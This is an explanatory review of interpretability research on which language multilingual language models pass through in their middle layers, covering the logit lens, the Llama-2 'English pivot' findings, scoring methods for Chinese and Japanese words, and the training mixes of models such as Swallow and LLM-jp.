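# Pivot languages in Chinese-centric, Japanese-centric and balanced multilingual models

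## How English was found inside Llama-2

In translation, a pivot language is a third language used between two others, as when a translator produces a Korean edition of a Finnish novel from the English one. Research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, has borrowed the term. These models compute an answer in many successive steps, and researchers can convert the intermediate steps into words. The language of those words is the model's latent language, and it counts as a pivot when it is neither the input nor the output language. For example, English is the pivot when a model translates a French word into Chinese and the steps halfway through yield the English word.

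Researchers first saw English act as a pivot in models trained mostly on English text, which suggests that the pivot may be whatever language dominated the training. In that case, a model trained mostly on Chinese should pass through Chinese, one trained on a great deal of Japanese through Japanese, and one trained on an even mixture through several languages or none. Much of the work on this question starts from an experiment that Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) reported in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, on Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in July 2023.

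### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model predicts how a text continues. A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama-2's tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the models. This method starts from small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so frequent words tend to become single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces. A character missing from the vocabulary is split into the bytes that encode it.

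Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. The layer then adds its output to the vector that came in. The vector at each token position therefore accumulates information from layer to layer, while its length stays the same. The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

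To get from its last hidden state to a word, the model multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix, $U$, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the hidden state points in much the same direction as the token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score $z_t$ receives the probability $e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

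All the numbers in these matrices come from pretraining. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the numbers to make the tokens that actually followed a little more probable. This procedure does not prescribe a language for the middle layers.

### The logit lens

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the unembedding matrix fits all of them. The logit lens takes advantage of this ("logit" is the technical name for a token's score). It applies the model's final step too early, to the hidden state $h^{(j)}$ that layer $j$ has produced at the last position of the prompt:

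$$P(x_{n+1} \mid h^{(j)}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(U h^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $x_{n+1}$ is the next token, and $h^{(j)}$ has already had the rescaling that the model applies before its real output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

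The remaining layers do add something, and pretraining fits $U$ only to the last hidden state, so $U$ may decode information in an intermediate layer badly or miss it. To address this, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because the correction is trained to reproduce the model's final output. If the intermediate word is English and the final one Chinese, this training would tend to remove the English they were looking for.

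### From "fleur" to "花"

The idea that chatbots work internally in English was already circulating when Wendler and colleagues set out to test it. They cite a 2023 Estonian news item claiming that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

Llama-2 was a good subject because Meta had published both the models and a breakdown of their training text. The models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. Meta's language detector classed 89.70% of the training text as English. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because it included programming code. German made up 0.17%, French 0.16%, Chinese and Russian 0.13% each, and Japanese 0.10%. The Chinese portion was still large in absolute terms, at 2.6 billion of the two trillion training tokens by Wendler and colleagues' estimate. That estimate is probably rough,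 because Meta's percentages seem to count documents rather than tokens.

The logit lens yields tokens, and a token can belong to more than one language, as "an" does in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts whose obvious next word belonged to only one language. They began with Chinese, which has many single-token words and no spaces, and searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations were also single tokens. This gave them 139 words, mostly nouns. They translated the list into German, French and Russian and removed every word that began with the same token as its English counterpart, such as French "photographier" (English "photograph"). That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

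They put these words into three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt shows four words with their translations, say from French into Chinese, then a fifth French word followed by the Chinese label and an opening quotation mark. The repetition task has the same layout but uses a single language, so the model only has to copy the fifth word. In the cloze task, the prompt shows two solved examples, then a sentence with a missing word, for instance the word for something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

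For each prompt and layer, the researchers recorded the probability of the correct word in the target language and the probability of its English equivalent. Words in languages other than Chinese and English are often split into several tokens, so for those languages they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. The two probabilities need not sum to one, since other tokens can also have some probability.

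One example prompt ends with the French word "fleur" and asks for its Chinese translation. In the lower layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the logit lens gives no relevant token. In higher layers, the most probable token is the English word "flower", although the prompt contains only French and Chinese. At the last layer, it is "花", the correct answer.

Averaged over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese, the largest model shows the same sequence:

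- In layers 1 to 40 neither the Chinese word nor the English one has any noticeable probability. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely it is spread over the vocabulary, is about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a completely even spread.
- In layers 41 to 70 entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits, and the English word is more probable than the Chinese.
- In layers 71 to 80 entropy stays low and the Chinese word overtakes the English.

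The two smaller models followed the same order on both the cloze and translation tasks. The order also held in the German, French and Russian tests, and in Mistral-7B, a model from a French company.

Chinese was an exception in the copying task. When Llama-2 had only to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose alongside that of its English equivalent, sometimes faster. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model relies less on English when a language has its own tokens. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. A result in their appendix is hard to reconcile with this explanation: Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers during copying, though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. The exception still has no good explanation. The word's presence in the prompt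 is not enough to explain it, because Llama-2 still went through English when copying German, French and Russian words.

Later experiments reproduced the main pattern. *OpenSeal* (2026), a report on building a language model for Southeast Asia, ran the Chinese cloze task at successive stages of training and found that English was strongest in intermediate layers, around layer 24, while Chinese gained strength in deeper ones. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the translation test on Llama-2-7B and also found a strong English signal. Across their models, however, English was less prominent when they classified hidden states by position instead of decoding them.

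Wendler and colleagues acknowledged that testing single words in a rigid format was narrow. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) ran a broader test in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of the words written by Google's Gemma-2-27B, 69% by Mixtral-8x22B, 55% by Llama-3.1-70B and 41% by Aya-23-35B, a model designed for 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23.

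### Concepts that lie close to English

In the second half of their paper, Wendler and colleagues give a geometric argument that Llama-2 does something other than translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花", although that would be an easy conclusion to draw.

The argument starts from the fact that the logit lens can miss information in a hidden state. Suppose hidden states had three dimensions and the rows of $U$ all lay in a horizontal plane. A token's score depends on how far the hidden state points along that token's row, so the hidden state's height above the plane would not affect any score, but later layers could still use it. In the largest Llama-2 model, the rows of $U$ spread over all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly. A quarter of the principal components, the directions along which the rows vary most, account for half of their variance. A hidden state can therefore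 point mostly in directions that barely affect token scores.

To measure how far it does, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity they called token energy. In terms of the angles between vectors, its square is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary and $u_t$ is the row of $U$ for token $t$. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the tokens, and the denominator is the same average between the tokens themselves. An energy of 100% would mean that the hidden state lies as near to the vocabulary as a typical token does.

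In the 70-billion model, token energy stays around 20% up to layer 70, through all the layers in which English leads, and rises to 30% only when Chinese takes the lead. This fits poorly with the idea that the model translates into an English word, such as "flower", and then starts again from that word. In that case, one would expect the hidden state to move close to the token embeddings halfway through the layers, and it does not.

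Wendler and colleagues proposed that the hidden state passes through three regions. The first layers combine tokens into larger units of meaning and have little to do with predicting the next word. In the middle layers, the hidden state lies in a concept space, where it represents a concept, such as a flower, along with context and the language required for the answer. The last layers turn the concept into a word of that language and drop information the prediction no longer needs. The logit lens shows English in the middle layers because, of all the tokens that could express the concept, the English one is closest to the hidden state. They attributed this to the large amount of English in the training text. They wrote that English could still be called a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

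The measurements are consistent with this account but do not quite establish it. Low token energy shows that much of the hidden state does not affect the immediate choice of word. It does not show that the rest represents a concept, or that French and Chinese prompts lead to the same one, and the researchers acknowledged that they understood little about how the space is structured. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues later tested the idea directly by moving hidden states from one prompt into another. Schut and colleagues disagreed with the account, arguing that the space in which models make their choices is itself centred on English.

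Both readings leave the source of the bias unsettled. English made up nine tenths of Llama-2's training text, and the Llama-2 study plausibly attributes the bias to this exposure, but it examined only models trained mostly on English. The tokeniser also favoured English, and the test used only Chinese words whose English translation was a single token. Even the hypothesis that Schut and colleagues defended, of a space centred on English, adds in brackets "or centered on the main pretraining language".

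Those two descriptions predict the same result for Llama-2 but different results for a Chinese-centric model. English should appear there too if it has some advantage of its own, whereas Chinese should replace it if the result depends on the training mix. Wendler and colleagues recommended repeating their test on versions of Llama-2 with a different mix of languages, and on models with tokenisers less biased towards English.

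## What counts as a pivot language and how it is scored

When Llama-2 translated French into Chinese, the task contained no English, so the English in its middle layers had to come from the model. A Japanese model is harder to test because the obvious task for it is one in Japanese. Japanese words in the middle layers are then much weaker evidence of a pivot language, since they may be left over from the question or belong to an answer the model has already found.

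### Latent languages and pivots

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks a model's latent language, the language of its decoded words, from layer to layer because that language can change during a single run. The same model can produce English words at layer 20 and Chinese words at layer 35, and a single layer can favour words from two languages.

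A pivot must be neither the input nor the output language, so the same decoded word can count as a pivot in one task and not in another. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, also calling a model's main training languages its pivot languages. That usage assumes that the main training language acts as a pivot, which is what the experiments are supposed to test.

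A Japanese research project trained LLM-jp from scratch on English and Japanese text. When the model fills a gap in a Japanese sentence, its middle layers yield mostly Japanese words. Japanese may be its pivot, as English is for Llama-2, in which case it would pass through Japanese whatever the task. Or it may have no pivot and work in the language of the prompt. Either explanation would account for the Japanese words, so more prompts of this kind would not help to choose between them. Translation tasks with Japanese on only one side would not help either. The Japanese words could be an early form of the answer when the model translates from French into Japanese, or traces of the input when it translates from Japanese into French.

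A task in two other languages does distinguish between the accounts. If LLM-jp translates French into Chinese, a Japanese word in the middle layers is in neither the input language nor the output language. Zhong and colleagues ran both kinds of task in their 2024 study. One group had Japanese as the output language and included translation from French, copying and gap-filling. The other left Japanese out and included translation between French and Chinese in both directions, as well as copying and gap-filling within each of those languages. In an example of a positive result from the 2025 study, Zhong and colleagues asked LLM-jp for the Chinese translation of "préparation", which is 准备, and its middle layers yielded 準備, the Japanese form of the word.

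English text can serve the same purpose for a Chinese model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave English Wikipedia sentences to Baichuan-2, a model they class as Chinese-dominant. This is a demanding test because both the input and the text to be predicted are in English, yet the intermediate layers leaned towards Chinese.

Aya-23, a model designed for 23 languages, is harder to classify. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter version translate English words into Chinese and found Japanese tokens in layers 20 to 27. Japanese meets the definition of a pivot because it is neither the input nor the output language. English was stronger in those layers, but it cannot count as a pivot in this task because it was the input language. Trinley and colleagues attribute the Japanese tokens to the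 relationship between Japanese and Chinese. If they are right, Japanese appears because the target is Chinese, and it should be weak or absent when the model translates Spanish into German. In Llama-2, by contrast, English appeared with nearly every combination of languages. Both cases fit the definition, but only the Llama-2 result suggests that the model generally works through one language.

### Decoding, nearness and use

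The statement that a model pivots through English can mean three things:

- English words can be decoded from its middle layers.
- Its hidden states lie near those that English text produces.
- Its later layers use English-like content to produce the answer.

Most of the direct evidence on Chinese and Japanese models comes from decoding their intermediate layers. Several papers' titles refer to the language a model "thinks" in. Zhong and colleagues (2024) define this narrowly to mean that decoding the model's intermediate layers gives higher probabilities to words in that language.

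To measure nearness, researchers record the hidden states that texts in known languages produce, then check which group a new hidden state most resembles. This differs from nearness between a hidden state and the rows of the unembedding matrix. Wu and colleagues point out that, if the dot product is the measure of similarity, a hidden state is closer to an English token than to a Chinese one exactly when the logit lens gives the English token a higher probability. A hidden state that is close to English in this sense may still be far from the states that English sentences produce, and the reverse is also possible. Bayazit and colleagues found that the two kinds of measurement often disagree about the same hidden states.

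Neither measurement shows that later layers use the English-like content. English words could be decodable at layer 20 even if every later layer ignored whatever made them so. To test for use, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, and replace a hidden state in the target run with the corresponding one from the source run:

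$$h^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h^{(j)}(S)$$

The model then completes the target run from layer $j$ onwards. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the patching study above, paired a prompt for translating "book" from German into Italian with one for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. After the replacement, the model could answer with either concept in either language. If it answered "lemon" in Italian, for example, that would mean the copied state had passed on the output language but not the concept.

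Patching a whole hidden state moves the English-like part along with everything else, so it can't show on its own that a model uses a pivot. A more direct test would change only the English-like part and check whether the Chinese answer changed to match. Wu and colleagues came closer to this test by using English to steer models that were processing other languages.

There is no independent record of a model's latent language to check these methods against, so Bayazit and colleagues treat every score as an estimate. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their comparison which method best reflects the model's internal computation.

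### Scoring a known word

In a translation or gap-filling task, the researcher knows the correct word in every language of interest. If each of these words is a single token, the score of language $\ell$ at layer $j$ is the logit-lens probability of its token $t_\ell$:

$$P_j(\ell) = P\left(x_{n+1} = t_\ell \mid h^{(j)}\right)$$

Wendler and colleagues could use this score for Chinese and English because they had picked their words to fit it. Longer words need another method. In both of their studies, Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens:

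$$P_j(w) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m$$

The researcher reads $p_1$, the probability of the word's first token, from layer $j$ at the last position of the prompt. They then append that token to the prompt, whether or not the model would have chosen it, and run the model again to read $p_2$, the second token's probability, from layer $j$ at the new last position. They repeat this for the rest of the word's $m$ tokens.

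The product covers the whole word, but it tends to penalise words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. Three tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give a product of 0.34, less than a single token with a probability of 0.5. The later factors may also be weak evidence of the latent language, because once 準 is in the prompt, 備 is easy to predict and the prompt already contains part of the Japanese answer.

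The third method is the sum over possible first tokens from the Llama-2 study, and it needs only one run:

$$S_j(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P\left(x_{n+1} = t \mid h^{(j)}\right)$$

For "flower", the set $\mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)$ contains every vocabulary token that begins the word, from "f" and "fl" up to the full word, with and without a leading space. For 花, Wendler and colleagues count the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it. Dumas and colleagues extend the sum to synonyms, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for "shop". Trinley and colleagues also sum over synonyms, and apply a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Without synonyms, a language's score is too low whenever the model gives a higher probability to a correct word that is missing from the list.

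The product and the sum can rank languages differently. Suppose a Japanese model is translating "préparation" into Chinese, with invented numbers throughout. At one middle layer, the logit lens gives "prepar" a probability of 0.18, "pre" 0.07, "prep" 0.05, 準 0.24 and the first byte of 準 0.02. The same layer gives "ation" a probability of 0.90 after "prepar", and 備 a probability of 0.95 after 準.

| Method | English "preparation" | Japanese 準備 | Higher score |
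|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of possible beginnings | 0.18 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26 | English |
| Product of tokens | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 | 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228 | Japanese |

English leads in the sum because of the short tokens "pre" and "prep", which might equally be the start of "president" or "preposition". The product leaves them out and follows only one way of splitting each word, which would be a mistake if the model was about to write "preparation" in shorter pieces. These numbers alone are not enough to tell whether English or Japanese was the latent language.

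To compare prompts, Bayazit and colleagues divide each summed score by the total for all candidate languages:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{S_j(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} S_j(\ell')}$$

Dividing each language's score by the total turns the scores into shares, but the shares don't show how small the scores were. If English scores 0.02 and Japanese 0.01, with no other candidates, their shares are 67% and 33%, even though 97% of the probability went to other tokens.

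From these shares, Bayazit and colleagues calculate a pivot rate, the fraction of $N$ prompts on which the leading language differs from a reference language $\ell_x$:

$$\text{pivot rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{\ell} q_x(\ell) \neq \ell_x\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a translation task, the reference may be either the source or the target language. If it is the source, Chinese in the middle layers of a French-to-Chinese run counts as a pivot, even though the answer is in Chinese. The stricter definition used here requires the leading language to differ from both the source and the target. A narrow lead can also produce a pivot by chance, so for part of their analysis Bayazit and colleagues count only cases in which the leading language has a share of at least 0.6.

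### Scoring ordinary text

Ordinary text does not come with a list of correct next words in each language. Wu and colleagues therefore score the whole vocabulary. They first run the model's tokeniser on web text in each language $z$ and count how often each token $w$ occurs, which gives $p(w \mid z)$. Bayes' rule then turns this into the probability that a given token belongs to a given language:

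$$p(z \mid w) = \frac{p(w \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(w \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

They use a uniform prior, meaning that $p(z)$ is the same for every language and cancels out. The score of a language at layer $j$ is the sum over the vocabulary $V$ of each token's logit-lens probability, weighted by how strongly the token points to that language:

$$p(z \mid h^{(j)}) \propto \sum_{w \in V} p(z \mid w)\, P\left(x_{n+1} = w \mid h^{(j)}\right)$$

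They then average the result over all positions in the text. In another invented example, 音 accounts for 3 in every 10,000 tokens of Japanese text and 1 in every 10,000 of Chinese text, and these are the only two candidate languages. The token then counts as 75% Japanese and 25% Chinese. If a layer gives 音 a probability of 0.4, the token adds 0.3 to the Japanese score and 0.1 to the Chinese score.

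The prior matters most for tokens that languages share. If Wu and colleagues had used the training mix of an English-dominated model as the prior, with 90% for English and 10% for French, a token equally common in both languages would have counted as 90% English. A uniform prior splits it evenly, so a language is less likely to score highest merely because it dominates the training data. Wu and colleagues note that a realistic prior would have made their trends stronger.

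The language-level score works on any text, but it does not measure whether the decoded words make sense. A layer that yields random English words can score as English just like one that yields the right English word, so a high score is weaker evidence of a pivot than a correct word in a third language.

Bayazit and colleagues use a different method for unrestricted text. They generate short continuations from an intermediate layer and pass them to a program that identifies languages. For nearness, they need no vocabulary at all. At each layer, they fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the hidden states that up to 100 prompts in each language produce, and calculate which distribution a new hidden state $h$ fits best:

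$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

The mean $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the hidden states for language $\ell$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ describes how widely they spread. Every language starts with the same prior, as in the method of Wu and colleagues. The groups may differ in script or subject matter as well as in language, and the method could pick up those differences instead.

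### Telling Chinese from Japanese

Japanese borrowed its kanji from Chinese, and many words are written the same way in both languages. One of them is 花 ("flower"), which was used in the Llama-2 experiment. The shared spelling did not matter there because the only other candidate was English, but in a Japanese model the word could not show whether the latent language was Japanese or Chinese.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) applied the logit lens to a model trained to write out its reasoning in Japanese, and classified the decoded tokens only as English or non-English because the method could not separate Japanese from Chinese. Jinnai counted the finished reasoning as Japanese if it contained any hiragana, a script that Chinese does not use. This test does not work for a single decoded noun such as 準備, which contains no hiragana.

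Zhong and colleagues dealt with the problem by selecting words that have the same meaning in Japanese and Chinese but different written forms, such as 準備 and 准备. They took these words from a database that compares Japanese kanji vocabulary with Chinese, then used GPT-4 to find the English and French equivalents and corrected its mistakes. The final list had 166 sets of words.

Some of these pairs differ in only one character. "Principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, and "music" is 音楽 and 音乐. If the tokeniser gives 原 or 音 its own token, a score based only on the first token cannot separate such pairs, but one that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens can.

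Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, writes "preparation" as 準備 and "principle" as 原則, just as Japanese does, so the pairs separate Japanese only from simplified Chinese. In a model trained on a lot of Japanese and little Chinese, 準備 is still more likely to be Japanese. A decoded 音楽 ("music") would be better evidence, because traditional Chinese writes the word as 音樂.

Byte tokens also complicate scoring. Most Chinese and Japanese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, the encoding that Llama-2's tokeniser falls back on. In the "préparation" example, the expected Chinese answer begins with 准, and the logit lens can show only its first byte, 0xE5. The same byte begins 4,096 different characters, including the 原 that both languages use for "principle". Six first bytes cover the main block of about 21,000 characters that Chinese and Japanese share. A summed score that includes first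 bytes therefore also counts probability for words that begin with thousands of other characters. The product avoids this by including all three bytes, but it then has more factors than for a character with its own token.

The size of this error varies between models. According to Zhong and colleagues, Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training in Japanese, has a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens, and LLM-jp 2.0 has 96,867, about three times as many as Llama-2. The same Japanese word may be one token in LLM-jp and several bytes in Llama-2, so part of a difference in their scores may come from the tokenisers rather than the latent language.

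Single characters are more likely than longer words to be single tokens, but their meanings are often vague. The Chinese answers in the Llama-2 prompts include 德 for "virtue" and 座 for "seat". In modern Chinese, 德 is also short for Germany, and 座 is a counting word for mountains and buildings. Zhong and colleagues chose two-character words for this reason, so they needed a score that could cover several tokens.

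In running text, tokens do not always match words. Wu and colleagues give the example of 今天是开心的一天 ("today is a happy day"). Llama-3's tokeniser splits 开心 ("happy") into two tokens and joins the particle 的 to the first half of the next word. Wu and colleagues wanted Chinese tokens that were complete words with single-token English translations, and only 今天 ("today") qualified in this sentence.

### Words shared by English and French

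English and French share an alphabet and many words. "Table" and "fruit" have the same spelling and meaning in both, so decoding them does not show which language is the latent one. Removing identical translations is not enough, because an English answer can also be a French synonym. If the French answer is "voiture" and the English one is "automobile", a French model about to output "automobile", which is also a French word for a car, would be counted as using English.

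Zhong and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind in Lucie-7B, which was trained on roughly equal amounts of English and French. On French gap-filling tasks, the model sometimes gave the English answer a higher probability than the French one. They caution that their word list is poorly suited to evaluating French models.

Languages share parts of words even more often than whole words. Under the rule that counts possible beginnings of a word, "f" and "fl" count towards French "fleur" as well as English "flower". Zhong and colleagues found "prepar" in Llama-2 and read it as English. It could also begin Spanish "preparación" or Italian "preparazione", although English is by far the most likely reading in a model trained mostly on English.

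Researchers handle such tokens in different ways. Dumas and colleagues make sure that no token counts for two languages or two concepts. Bayazit and colleagues do not discard a word just because its English and target-language forms begin with the same token, so a shared token can count for both languages. This brings the languages' scores closer together and can make a language seem present when it is not. *LinguaMap* (2026) avoids fragments by decoding a full sequence of tokens at each layer and identifying the language from whole words. This shows whether "fl" begins "flower" or "fleur", but "table" remains ambiguous because it is a word in both English and French.

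## What the training mix is, and what happens when only the mix is changed

In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) made Swallow by training Llama-2 on about 100 billion further tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Llama-2 had already been trained on two trillion tokens, about nine tenths of them English. Whether Swallow's pivot language matches its training data therefore depends on whether one counts the original, mostly English text or the added, mostly Japanese text.

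### Counting a language's share

Zhong and colleagues listed both totals in their 2024 study, so the shares over the two stages together are easy to work out:

$$\text{English} = \frac{0.897 \times 2000 + 0.10 \times 100}{2000 + 100} = \frac{1804}{2100} \approx 85.9\%$$

$$\text{Japanese} = \frac{0.001 \times 2000 + 0.90 \times 100}{2000 + 100} = \frac{92}{2100} \approx 4.4\%$$

Swallow's last stage was nine-tenths Japanese, but its training as a whole was about 86% English. Token counts from the two stages are not quite comparable, because Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama-2's vocabulary before the second stage. The larger vocabulary encodes their Japanese web text in 56.2% fewer tokens. With Llama-2's original tokeniser, the 90 billion Japanese tokens would have been about 205 billion, and the overall Japanese share would be roughly 9%, still far below the English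 share.

The overall share is a poor guide to how well Swallow handles Japanese. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 46.3 on the Japanese tests that Fujii and colleagues ran, compared with 39.6 for Llama-2 and 28.9 for an early LLM-jp model of the same size. Swallow also kept most of its English ability, though its English average fell from 54.0 to 49.2. To limit this kind of forgetting, one tenth of the second stage was English text, split evenly between web pages and scientific papers.

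Shares also don't show how much text a model was trained on. LLM-jp 2.0, the version in the 2024 study, had equal amounts of English and Japanese. Zhong and colleagues give its total as 300 billion tokens, while the LLM-jp project describes a corpus of about 260 billion. Using the higher figure, LLM-jp 2.0 processed 150 billion Japanese tokens, compared with Swallow's 92 billion. Its Japanese share was 11 times as large as Swallow's, but it processed less than twice as much Japanese text. Most of the difference in share comes from English, of which Swallow processed 12 times as much. If Japanese turns out to be stronger in LLM-jp's middle layers than in Swallow's, the cause may be the smaller amount of English text rather than the larger amount of Japanese.

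An experiment on much smaller models separated the effect of English's share of the mix from the effect of the amount of text in other languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages and varied the proportion of English from 0% to 100%. In one series they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English displaced other languages. The loss on those languages, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, stayed fairly steady up to about 40% English and then rose. In the other series they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top. English could reach 60% of the mix with almost no effect on loss in the other languages. At that share, the other languages had 40 billion tokens between them in the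 first series and 90 billion in the second, which would explain the difference.

Recency is another complication, because the last text a model trains on is more likely to have a lasting effect when no later training can overwrite it. Foroutan and colleagues tested the order of languages in their 3-billion-parameter models. Some models began with English alone for the first quarter of training, some began with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and others had every language from the start. Adding new languages temporarily raised the loss on the earlier ones. By the end, all the schedules had about the same loss on languages other than English. However, every schedule used the full mix for at least the last half of training. The result may not apply to Swallow, whose final stage was almost entirely in one language and made up less than 5% of its tokens.

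Developers sometimes train on the same text twice. *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, a press release from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists the corpus of its largest LLM-jp-3 model: about 592 billion tokens of Japanese, 950 billion of English and 114 billion of code. The developers used about 400 billion of the Japanese tokens a second time. The distinct text was therefore about 57% English and 36% Japanese, but the model processed nearly equal numbers of tokens in the two languages. The dominant language is usually defined as the one with the largest share of training tokens, which counts repeated text each time it is used.

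These counts leave out post-training, the final stage, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. It uses much less text than pretraining. For the LLM-jp-3 models, the institute lists seven Japanese datasets and one English dataset at this stage. A chat version can therefore give different test results from its base model, even though the pretraining mix is the same.

### The published mixes

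Most of the figures below come from the two studies by Zhong and colleagues, which cover models with one or two main languages. For models built by continued pretraining, the published language shares describe only the added stage.

| Model | Training covered | English | Second language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | All pretraining | 89.7% | Japanese 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Swallow | Added stage | 10% | Japanese 90% | 0% |
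| Swallow | Both stages (calculated) | 85.9% | Japanese 4.4% | 9.7% |
| LLM-jp 2.0 | All pretraining | 50% | Japanese 50% | 0% |
| LLM-jp-3 | All pretraining | 45.8% | Japanese 48.6% | 7.4% (5.6% from token counts) |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Added stage | 0% | Chinese 100% | 0% |
| Baichuan-2 | All pretraining | Undisclosed | Chinese, undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen | All pretraining | Undisclosed | Chinese, undisclosed | Undisclosed |
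| Claire-Mistral | Added stage | 0% | French 100% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | All pretraining | 33.3% | French 32.1% | 34.6% |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | Added stage | 25% | Arabic 75% | 0% |
| Jais 6.7B | All pretraining | 59.0% | Arabic 29.4% | 11.6% |

The published percentages for LLM-jp-3's training mix add up to 101.8%. The token counts for each dataset on the National Institute of Informatics' model page, *llm-jp-3-13b*, total 1,007 billion for Japanese, 950 billion for English, 114 billion for code, and about 1 billion for Chinese and Korean together. That makes the mix 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English and 5.6% everything else, so the published 7.4% for everything else is probably a mistake. The list includes only 0.8 billion tokens of Chinese and no French dataset.

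Researchers label these models imprecisely. Zhong and colleagues put Jais among the models with a roughly equal mix, although it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. They also count Baichuan-2 as balanced between English and Chinese, while noting that its developers have not disclosed the proportions. Wu and colleagues class it as Chinese-dominant. Without the proportions, a Chinese pivot in Baichuan-2 can't show whether a language needs a majority of the training text to become a pivot.

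### Three predictions

The simplest prediction is that the language with the largest share of the training data becomes the pivot in every task. The pivot would then be English in Llama-2 and Japanese in LLM-jp-3. In Swallow, it would be English if all the training counts, or Japanese if the last stage matters most. This rule is hard to believe for LLM-jp-3, where Japanese leads English by less than three percentage points. It is more plausible that a language becomes more prominent in the middle layers as its share grows, which would also allow two languages to appear together.

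Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model may have several latent languages, and that their similarity to the source and target languages determines which ones appear. If so, LLM-jp-3 should pass through English when it handles French and through Japanese when it handles Chinese. When it translates from French into Chinese, English should be stronger in the earlier middle layers and Japanese in the later ones. The proposal doesn't specify how much text a language needs before it can play this role. English was still the strongest latent language in Llama-2, which was trained on an estimated 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, even when both the prompt and the answer were in Chinese. Researchers also need to fix a measure of similarity in advance, since Japanese is close to Chinese in script but not in grammar.

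The third prediction follows from the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2. If all the languages share this space, the decoded words may be only a by-product. Changing the mix might then replace English words with Japanese ones under the logit lens while the underlying computation stayed much the same. This account fits either pattern of decoded words, so the logit lens alone can't refute it. Testing it requires checking whether different languages use the same internal computation, and whether that computation persists when the mix changes.

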